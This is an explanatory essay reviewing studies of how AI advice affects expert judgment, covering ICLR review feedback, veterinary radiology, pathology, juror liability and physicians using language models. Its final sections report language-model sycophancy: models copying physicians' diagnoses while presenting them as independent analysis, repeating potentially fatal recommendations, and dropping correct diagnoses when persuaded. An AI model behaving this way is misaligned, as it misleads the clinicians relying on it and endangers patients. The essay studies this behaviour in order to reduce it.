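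Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% made more than trivial changes to their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the program's effect because it leaves out the 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but received no comments. Even if none of those reviewers changed anything, 22.4% of the whole feedback group would have made such changes, 13 percentage points more than in the control group.

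The table compares the two randomised groups, and the feedback group includes reviews that got no comments. For acceptance, a paper is in the feedback group if at least one of its reviews was in that group.

| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of authors' replies, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Average length of reviewers' responses, in words | 110 | 116 |
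| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. With roughly 3,850 papers in one group and 7,700 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on acceptance runs from about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the comments had at most a small effect on decisions. Reviewers who received comments were slightly more likely to change a score before the authors replied (8.1% against 7.5%), but the average change in scores did not differ significantly. Overall, the comments affected how reviewers explained their judgments much more than they affected scores or acceptance decisions.

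It is harder to tell whether the revised reviews were better. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from reviewers who had received three or four comments and adopted more than 60% of them. The result shows that adopting most of the comments tends to improve a review, but it doesn't show that the average reviewer's work improved that much. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which people who rated peer reviews were strongly biased by length.

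A longer and clearer review can still be wrong about the paper, and the trial had no correct answers to check the reviews against. Conferences have no agreed standard for which papers deserve acceptance. In a 2014 experiment at another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. The blood-bank studies are much smaller, but they can measure whether a critic helps people be right more often.

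The trial also shows how easily a program that criticises a review can end up writing part of it. One reviewer had objected that a paper tested its method only on classifying images. The program suggested making this comment more useful by asking how the authors would adapt the method to other visual tasks, and it gave two example questions. The reviewer pasted both into the review word for word, so the authors had to answer questions written by a language model, although the original objection was the reviewer's own.

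In another case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. After the program flagged that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to Llama 3. The reviewer may have meant Llama 3 all along, or may have wanted to keep an objection after losing the reason for it, which would be anchoring on one's own first answer.

### When the critic makes no comment

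A critic keeps the person's first judgment independent of the AI, but the absence of comments can influence her final one. Suppose a technologist gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a critic comments on 80% of her wrong answers (160) and 5% of her right ones (40). Of the 800 answers without a comment, 40 are wrong. That is 5%, compared with 20% of all her answers, so she is justified in feeling more confident when no comment appears.

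Suppose that some unusual cases fall outside the program's rules, so it never comments on them. Her error rate on those cases remains at least 20%, and may well be higher because they are unusual. If she can't tell them apart from the rest, she will assume that their risk is 5% too. She may also stop double-checking, which would be an error of omission as the term is used for automation bias.

Prescribing software provides more direct evidence, because it works as a critic when it warns a doctor about a drug she has chosen. In experiments by David Lyell and colleagues, medical students using such software made fewer prescribing errors when its alerts were correct. When it failed to warn them of a dangerous prescription, they made more errors than students who had no alerts. However, the scenarios specified which drugs to prescribe, so the experiments did not test whether a missing alert is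 as misleading to someone who has chosen the drug herself.

At ICLR, a reviewer who took receiving no comments as approval would usually have been mistaken. Of the 3,521 selected reviews that received none, the program had rated 2,692 as already good enough. It had drafted comments on the other 829, but these failed the automated tests. Including the control group, 25,885 reviews received no comments, and the program had approved only about 10% of them. The trial did not measure whether reviewers assumed that no comments meant approval.

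The absence of a comment was especially weak evidence that a reviewer had not misread the paper, which is the most serious kind of fault. The program could flag a misreading only if it was certain and could quote a passage that proved it. Thakkar and colleagues set this rule to avoid false accusations, and as a result the program rarely commented on misreadings. Most of its comments concerned vagueness. A reviewer who received four comments about wording could easily conclude that the program, which had read the whole paper, had found nothing wrong with her understanding of it.

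Making the critic comment more freely would reduce this problem but produce more false alarms, which make up a larger share of the comments that skilled people receive. If a technologist gets only 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, a critic with the detection rates above comments on 16 of her errors and 49 of her correct answers. Three-quarters of its comments are now mistaken, although the program has not changed. She might reasonably start to ignore it and miss the 16 useful comments. A less confident colleague might give in and change correct answers. The ICLR trial's size and statistical significance don't show how often its critic was mistaken, because nobody determined which comments were right. Reviewers adopted fewer than a fifth of the 69,836 comments, but some of the rest may have been sound advice that arrived too close to the deadline.

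The critic can partly remedy this by reporting what it checked, even when it finds no fault. Hagglund points out that a critic with limited knowledge can show the user how reliable its comments are. A blood-bank program could report that it had checked every rule-out but had no rules for an unusual pattern of reactions. This works for a program with written rules, but a language model's list of what it checked may not match what its comments depended on. An organisation would still have to plant errors of each kind and count how many the critic catches.

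The argument that critics preserve independence also assumes that the person did the original work, which is increasingly doubtful in peer review. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, classified about 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Such software makes mistakes, and a reviewer may use AI only to polish the wording of her own assessment. But if she submits a review that a model wrote, the critic will be commenting on another AI's judgment, and the conference's record of her first version will not contain any person's independent judgment.

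## Veterinary radiologists: recording a reading before seeing the AI's

The blood-bank critic commented on the technologist's work but never showed her a complete answer of its own. In a human-first design, reviewers see the AI's complete answer after recording their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this design with AI-first among experts doing a familiar task. The participants were veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering both designs for its own use.

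### Forty dogs and 33 possible findings

Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each dog. An AI tool gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more with a red triangle. The AI-first group saw the scores and flags alongside the X-ray from the start. The human-first group completed the whole form before pressing a button to reveal the AI's results, and could then revise any answer.

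The researchers selected 24 radiologists and balanced the groups for years of experience and for earlier work labelling images for AI. Only 19 finished, 11 in the AI-first group and eight in the human-first group. The researchers based the correct answers on the majority opinion of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists who had each read the images independently. They deliberately chose many images on which the panel had disagreed, which makes any influence from the AI easier to detect but also makes the correct answers less certain.

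| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Marked a finding that the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Jump in marking at the 60% threshold | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
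| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The agreement rates in the first row are less impressive than they look, because the AI flagged only 11% of the findings. A radiologist who marked every finding absent would have agreed with it 89% of the time. The gap on flagged findings, 71% against 65%, is more informative, but its one-sided p-value of 0.07 counts as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05.

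A radiologist may mark a flagged finding because the flag influenced her, or because the finding is plainly visible and the AI detected it too. The threshold helps separate these explanations. Findings that score 59% and 60% should look about equally convincing on the X-ray, but only the second gets a flag. If radiologists mark the second much more often, the flag is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. The AI-first group marked 20% of findings that scored just below the threshold (55% to 59%) and 48% of those just above it (60% to 65%). The human-first group marked 25% and 40%. The jumps of 0.24 and 0.11 come from curves fitted to all the scores, and the difference between them is significant (p < 0.01).

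The human-first group's jump of 0.11 is odd, because its members gave nearly all their answers before any flag appeared. After the reveal they added 47 flagged findings, about 4% of the flagged findings they had judged. Unless those additions were concentrated just above the threshold, most of the 0.11 must come from the X-rays themselves. The findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see, for example. Both groups judged the same findings, so the difference of 0.13 is probably a better estimate of the early display's effect than 0.24.

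Showing the AI's output first mainly affected findings that would not endanger the animal. The AI-first group marked 76% of flagged non-critical findings, compared with 65% in the human-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists looked harder when more was at stake. The researchers chose this breakdown only after seeing the main results, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

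### Accuracy and time

On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to disagree least, the AI-first group was more accurate than the human-first group when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong (62% versus 66%). Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the standard error of the 66% figure is four percentage points, so chance could easily explain the difference when the AI was wrong.

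Across all findings, the AI-first group was 91% accurate, the human-first group 90% and the AI alone 94%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present. Marking everything absent would have scored 93%, better than either group of specialists, while missing every sick dog. The study was also too small to detect a one-point difference between the groups.

The researchers had expected the human-first design to be much slower, but the average times per image were almost identical, at 189 seconds for AI-first and 191 for human-first. Individual radiologists' averages varied widely, from little more than a minute to over six. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is therefore wide, ranging from human-first being about 80 seconds faster to about 85 seconds slower, so a hospital could not conclude that recording a reading first adds no time. The human-first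 radiologists also rated the AI lower for speeding up their work, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group.

### Seventy changes in 10,560 answers

The eight human-first radiologists gave 10,560 answers and changed 70 of them after seeing the AI's. Of these changes, 65 were towards the AI. The radiologists had initially disagreed with the AI on roughly 1,200 findings, so they switched towards it in about 5% of those cases.

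The radiologists mostly kept the views they had formed from the evidence. This could be a success for a company that wants a check on its AI, or the radiologists could have been stubborn. The published figures allow a rough test. After the revisions, the radiologists still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings. They were wrong on 10% of all findings and the AI on 6%. Each answer is either present or absent, so exactly one side is right in every disagreement. For the error rates to differ by four points, the AI must have been right in disagreements covering about 7.5% of all findings, and the radiologists in disagreements covering about 3.5%. The AI was therefore right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

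By the panel's standard, these radiologists would have made fewer errors if they had always deferred to the AI. This is some evidence of stubbornness, but the panel's members often disagreed with each other, and some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

Effort may also explain the low switch rate. Revising meant reopening a finished form with 33 entries, and the radiologists often spent little time on the AI's results. They knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. Radiologists could also say whether they wanted a colleague's opinion. When they had marked a finding the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted one 11% of the time and the human-first group 6%. These rates are imprecise, but they suggest that disagreement with the AI raised more doubt when radiologists saw it while still making up their minds.

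The radiologists' reluctance to switch would have mattered less if the company had sent the 1,200 disagreements to arbitration, but the human-first design as tested had no such step.

### Why people discount advice

Psychologists had already seen this reluctance in people who take advice from other people. They call it egocentric discounting, or giving one's own opinion more weight than an equally good opinion from someone else. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) attribute it to people knowing why they hold their own view but seeing only the adviser's conclusion.

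In their first experiment, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. One group entered an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. Their average error fell from 91 calories to 76, although they kept their own figure unchanged in more than half the cases. The other group saw six people's estimates for each food, with a letter in place of its name. Their average error was only 66, because they had no opinion of their own to favour. The plain average of the six figures would have been more accurate than either group, with an error of about 55.

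A second experiment, with 89 students, tested whether recording a first estimate caused the larger errors. Nobody entered a first estimate, but one group knew the food and the other did not. The average errors were again 76 and 66. People who can see the evidence apparently form a view and defend it whether or not they write it down. Removing the first-answer box from a human-first form may therefore lose the record of the reviewer's judgment without making her any more open to advice.

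Delaying the evidence did help. In a third experiment, students first made an estimate from the advice alone, then learned what the food was and could revise. Their final error was 66, against 78 for students who knew the food throughout. A radiologist doing the same would study the AI's diagnosis before seeing the X-ray, which would abandon independent judgment altogether. The students could rely on the advice because they had five advisers whose errors partly cancelled out, but a radiologist using a single AI would have no other advice to offset its mistakes.

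The advisers in these experiments were people, but the results may carry over to AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines data from participants who received advice labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. The participants changed their beliefs by similar amounts under both labels.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. People therefore had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they switched more often when the AI was right.

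Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had seen neither answer, settled each disagreement. When the AI was right, that person would have chosen its answer 71% of the time, twice as often as the people who received it as advice. Commitment to a first answer probably explains part of this gap. Another part may arise because everyone in the advice group had already misread the case once, and the second person had not. When the AI was wrong, the second person would have rejected its answer only 47% of the time, much less often than the advice group, because people working independently often made the same mistakes as the AI. Reluctance to switch therefore protects against the AI's errors, and whether it helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Radiologists reading chest X-rays also lose accuracy by combining an AI's predictions badly with their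 own.

### Lay people made to commit, wait or ask

Recording an answer first is one of several ways to make people think before they accept advice. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, and doctors have long used others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 lay people recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

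Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and others worked without AI. In the forcing designs, participants had to commit to an answer first, wait 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the image, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. On the meals that the AI got wrong, participants named the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% with an immediate suggestion and 27% with forcing, so forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

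The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute. This fits the calorie experiments, since someone who has to look at a photograph while waiting will probably form a view of it.

Over all meals, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with an immediate suggestion (56%) and with forcing (57%), and more often than people without AI (42%). Forcing must therefore have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that people were correct on about 72% of those meals with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. Taken at face value, these figures mean that forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is uncertain, but the more accurate the AI is, the less likely forcing is to improve overall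 accuracy.

People also liked and trusted the system less in the conditions where they were better at catching its errors. An organisation that chose a design based on its reviewers' preferences might well choose the one that protects them least against the AI's mistakes.

Other experiments with lay people found smaller effects of order. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had online participants use an algorithm's risk scores to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release and whether borrowers would repay loans. Fogliato and colleagues report that making people predict before they saw the score improved performance only marginally. Under every arrangement Green and Chen tried, including when they predicted first, participants could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm were, and did not rely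 on the algorithm more when it performed better. An earlier crowdsourcing experiment by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton detected no difference between the orders.

### Doctors who did better with AI-first

The strongest results in favour of AI-first come from doctors. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) compared human-first with AI-first in two experiments with simulated AIs. In one, 12 radiologists each read 240 knee scans, half in each order, with an AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of the scans in each order, the AI also displayed a heat map of the regions that had most influenced its diagnosis. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), each working in only one order, with an AI that was right on 70% of them. The table gives the doctors' final accuracy for the knee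 scans and, for the ECGs, their accuracy before a later step in which they saw written explanations.

| | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, less expert, no heat map | 84% | 81% |
| Knee scans, more expert, no heat map | 85% | 85% |
| Knee scans, less expert, heat map | 73% | 83% |
| Knee scans, more expert, heat map | 80% | 86% |
| ECGs, residents | 63% | 83% |
| ECGs, specialists | 68% | 82% |

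AI-first was significantly more accurate in both experiments, but on the knee scans its advantage came entirely from the cases with heat maps. Without heat maps, human-first did as well or slightly better. The heat maps seem to have misled radiologists who had already committed to an answer, and it isn't obvious why. With 12 readers, none of the comparisons between individual designs was significant, so the pattern may not be real.

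The ECG result is surprising, and it is much larger and harder to dismiss. The AI was right on 70% of the cases, so residents who scored 83% must have corrected at least 43% of its wrong diagnoses, and more if they rejected any of its correct ones. Residents in the human-first group got only 45% of all cases right before they saw the AI's advice. Seeing the AI's advice first therefore seems to have barely reduced the residents' ability to catch errors, whereas the lay people with immediate suggestions caught hardly any. The result still calls for caution because the AI was wrong on only six ECGs and the researchers measured unaided accuracy only in the human-first group. They balanced the groups for expertise, but if the AI-first doctors happened to be better at reading ECGs, the apparent effect of the order would really be a difference in skill.

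Cabitza and colleagues suggest either that doctors who answer first anchor on their own diagnosis, or that an early AI answer replaces the doctor's gut reaction and frees her to reason about the case. Neither experiment tests these explanations. A later trial compared the two orders with physicians using a language model.

Despite their results, the researchers recommend using human-first at the start of a project and for short periods afterwards, so a hospital can check whether its doctors' unaided skills are fading.

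### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Reviewers usually have less time than experimenters give them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experiment measures how far experts move towards an AI whose estimates are sometimes poor. It does not compare human-first with AI-first, because everyone worked in the same sequence.

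With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. The researchers also counted how often an estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that some genetic tests need. In 29 of 560 cases, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right one with correct AI advice, but in 38 cases (7%), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side with the AI.

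In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 spoiled decisions both with and without the countdown, but the countdown raised their average error from 19 to 28 points. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

However, no group repeated the task without the AI, and these estimates are known to vary a lot. Some of the 38 changes for the worse might have happened anyway, since a person whose first estimate was right by luck may get it wrong the next time.

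The pathologists gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own, but the veterinary radiologists deferred to the AI in only 5% of disagreements. Part of the difference is that the pathologists were estimating percentages, which can be adjusted slightly, while the radiologists were judging whether a finding was present or absent. The pathologists had also had two weeks to forget their first estimates, which made them harder to defend. Waiting longer to show human-first reviewers the AI's answer might make them more open to its advice, but neither experiment tested this.

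### How jurors judge the two orders

Hospitals also have to consider how jurors would judge the choice. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this with 282 mock jurors in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (March 2026). The jurors read about a patient whose brain bleed was correctly flagged by the AI but missed by the radiologist. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the jurors learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, and the rest learned that he had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

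In the single-reading group, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% in the double-reading group (p = 0.0002; 95% confidence interval for the difference, about 11 to 33 percentage points). The case was hypothetical, and in a real trial lawyers would argue over the value of the second reading, but the effect is large enough to matter to a hospital's insurer.

Other information also changes how jurors assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same team. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient, compared with a third when jurors also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A hospital could therefore somewhat reduce its legal risk by documenting the AI's error rate, without changing the order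 of reading.

Bernstein's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (AJMC, 2026) presents the choice as a trade-off in which reading twice takes longer but lowers liability when the radiologist misses something. The veterinary study raises the possibility that human-first reading makes radiologists more likely to keep a wrong answer after a correct AI contradicts them, as the radiologist in the double-reading story did. If so, jurors would be more lenient towards a design that harms more patients. The hospital's legal advantage might also disappear if a radiologist records a bleed, then deletes it because the AI found nothing, since the patient's lawyer would have written proof that the radiologist's first reading was right. The experiment did not cover this case.

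## Physicians and language models: AI as first or second opinion

The AI tools in the radiology studies analysed an image and gave the same result whatever the reader thought. A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, and a physician who wants a second opinion may well type in her own diagnosis along with the case. In a human-first design, her diagnosis can then influence the AI's answer, even though she made it without the AI's help.

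### A trial of both orders

In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) let physicians use GPT-4 as they liked. These physicians scored only about two points higher than physicians without it (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8), although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than both groups. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring to test whether a fixed procedure would work better.

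They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case and then combine its analysis with the physician's. In this synthesis, GPT-4 listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two graders scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

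The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and could read its analysis before writing anything. The 43 in the human-first group, which the researchers call "AI as second opinion", first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. The two groups completed 254 cases.

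| | Overall score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Human-first, before the AI's response | 75% | not reported |
| Human-first, final answer | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI-first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The AI's reported score when working alone was 90%, which appears to be its median. Neither group of physicians did better.

The three-point difference between the orders has a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, so it could easily be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of ten points, which is more than the AI's entire benefit in the human-first group. The ten-point figure slightly overstates the trial's precision, because the calculation counted cases rather than physicians, and the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to the same order.

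AI-first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient (p = 0.026; 95% confidence interval, 1.1 to 16). These parts were worth four marks, so the advantage was about a third of a mark per case. The researchers used a simple t-test, which treats one physician's four cases as if four different physicians had done them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. This is still the trial's best evidence that order matters.

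Human-first review again shows what the AI changed. On the same four-mark scale, physicians improved their answers in 52 cases after seeing the AI's response and made them worse in 12, or 8%. Most of the losses and many of the gains were a single mark, which could reflect inconsistent grading. Of the changes of two marks or more, 29 were gains and one was a loss. The AI may have done as much or more harm in the AI-first group, but those physicians recorded no earlier answer to compare.

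Human-first took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not significant. Six physicians in that group had not followed the instructions, and excluding them increased the difference to 92 seconds, which was significant. Cases took over ten minutes, so the added time was 9% to 15%. The veterinary radiologists had shown almost no difference in average time, but they ticked boxes rather than writing out their reasoning twice.

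### The missing control group

The trial had no separate group of physicians working without AI. The 75% comes from the human-first group's first answers, which could exaggerate the benefit of the AI. Physicians may improve their answers simply by looking at a case again, and they may put less effort into a first answer when they know that help is coming.

A trial with kidney specialists and other physicians suggests that the measured benefit of AI depends on the baseline. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 participants to work either without AI or human-first with GPT-5. The human-first group had the correct diagnosis among its top three in 25.4% of cases before seeing the AI's suggestions and 57.5% after, a gain of 32 percentage points. Compared with the group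 without AI, which scored 37.2%, the gain was only 20 points.

The human-first group may have tried less hard on its first answers. It was also less experienced, with a median of 10 years against 15, which could explain some of the gap. If expecting advice does make people careless, the AI affects their first answers even though they haven't yet seen its advice, and an organisation that uses those answers to monitor its reviewers' skills will underestimate those skills.

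This problem was probably smaller in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The 75% score in that trial was close to the 74% median in the 2024 trial among physicians who worked without AI and so had no AI suggestions to wait for.

### When the AI has already seen the physician's answer

GPT-4 was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. The person running the sessions noticed that its analyses often looked like the physicians' anyway, so the researchers decided to check.

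The researchers took 29 sets of answers from the human-first group, covering two of the six cases, and compared each physician's three diagnoses with two AI analyses of the same case. The AI had seen the physician's answers when it wrote the first analysis. The second came from the AI-first group, where the AI had seen only the case. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 comparisons (48%) when it had seen them and 1 of 29 (3%) when it had not. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

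The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it covers only two cases, but a gap of 14 to 1 is far too large to blame on chance. It means the two groups differed in the content of the AI's advice as well as its order. The AI had partly copied its advice to the human-first group from the physicians themselves, so they had less to learn from it. This might account for some or all of the 8.9-point advantage of AI-first. A human-first design in which the AI saw only the case might have done as well as AI-first, but the trial did not include one.

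Copying also makes the AI's agreement less informative to the physician. In an invented example, a physician's leading diagnosis is right in 60% of difficult cases. An AI that has seen only the case includes her diagnosis in its list 90% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong. If her diagnosis is on the list, the probability that she is right rises from 60% to 87%. Now suppose that the AI has read her answer, and as a result includes it 97% of the time when she is right and 70% when she is wrong. The same agreement now raises the probability to only 68%. The physician could not tell the two situations apart, because the screen looks the same in both. In the trial, 97% of the human-first group said that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

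Everett and colleagues link the copying to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In ordinary sycophancy the user can see the agreement, but here the AI presented the physician's ideas as the result of its own analysis.

### The same effect in other models

GPT-4 was an old model by the time the trial appeared. Several of the same researchers then tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) gave the models 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, either alone or with a physician's diagnoses and next steps and an instruction not to mimic the physician. The study ran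 each case 20 times per condition.

When the physician's list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, all 21 configurations became more likely to list that diagnosis, by 20 percentage points on average. Some of this gain must be copying, but the study cannot show how much.

In the misleading version, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Although they added no wrong diagnoses, the models left out the correct one more often, by 5 points on average and by 30 for GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. So a physician who fails to think of a disease can make the AI less likely to mention it, just when she needs a second opinion. GPT-5 lost 10 points without reasoning but only 2 to 4 at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

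The models also repeated dangerous advice. Of the next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs and 30% in more than half of them.

In a further test, if a model had chosen the wrong diagnosis, the researchers gave it reasons for the right one, and if it had chosen correctly, they gave it reasons for a plausible wrong one. They then measured how often the models switched, a measure also used for human reviewers.

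| Model | Switched when the physician was right | Switched when the physician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o accepted almost every argument, so a physician who persuaded it learned nothing about whether she was right. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely accepted a bad argument, but it also rejected about three-quarters of the good ones. A model that is hard to persuade is annoying to discuss a case with, but it may be a better source of a second opinion because its agreement is some evidence that the physician is right.

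Opinions other than the physician's diagnosis can also sway a model. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient told a model that she had "Vorliera syndrome", an invented disease, and within one turn of the conversation the model abandoned its correct first diagnosis for hers. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* found that misleading hints lowered models' accuracy most when the hints seemed to come from an authority. The models' stated confidence fell much less than their accuracy, so a physician could not have used it to detect the problem.

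### Making the AI answer first, in private

The AI must answer before it receives the physician's view, even if the physician also answers before seeing the AI's. The software sends the AI only the case and stores its answer. The physician records her own answer without seeing the AI's, and the software shares the two answers only after both are recorded. This doesn't delay the physician, since the AI can finish before she opens the file.

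An AI-first design keeps the AI's opinion independent of the physician's, because she has written nothing for it to copy, but she then forms her own opinion after seeing the AI's. In the human-first design that Everett and colleagues used, physicians answered independently and were then told to give the AI their answers along with the case. Some of the six physicians who broke the instructions pasted in only the case, and they probably got a more independent second opinion than colleagues who followed them.

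Lopez and colleagues recommend a similar approach, called "model-first", for models that are easily swayed. The AI writes its diagnoses before it receives the physician's reasoning, and the physician can still make up her own mind before reading them.

Better instructions are a weaker alternative. When the researchers told GPT-5 that the physician was unsure of her reasoning, a misleading list no longer made it omit the correct diagnosis more often, but it still sometimes repeated the most dangerous next steps. The researchers also tried running the model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all configurations, this reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the model repeated from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful ones. Repeated runs are useful when the AI has to see the physician's plan, as a critic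 does. Otherwise, withholding the plan is simpler and more certain, since a model cannot copy text it never received.

The rule protects only the AI's first answer. Once the AI has seen the physician's answer, its synthesis of the two and anything it says afterwards may lean towards the physician's view. A hospital should therefore keep the AI's original answer on the screen beside the synthesis. The case description can also reveal an opinion, for instance if the physician who wrote it mentioned only the symptoms that fit her theory.

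Many physicians are unlikely to do any of this unprompted. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainee general practitioners in Germany described forming their own view first and then using a language model to check it. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. That is a sensible way to protect her own judgment, but if she types her suspicion into the chat, it may bias the model's answer.

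### When the AI's advice is wrong

The trials so far used the model's advice unaltered, but in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in it. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three cases contained the planted errors. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

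The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only on the three cases with errors, they must have lowered them by about 28 points on average in those cases.

This could be the ordinary effect of false information rather than a bias towards machines. A physician who receives a false laboratory result will also diagnose worse, but that doesn't show that she trusts laboratories too much. The comparison isn't exact, because she can't check a laboratory result from her desk, whereas the AI gave an opinion on a case that the physicians could review themselves. Still, the trial can't identify the cause, because it had no group that received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook.

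The cause affects what a hospital should do. If physicians trust AI in particular too much, teaching them about its weaknesses should help. If they follow plausible advice from any source, such teaching will do little, and the hospital needs either better advice or physicians who form a judgment without it. The trained physicians still lost 14 points, which is discouraging, but the study had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger loss.

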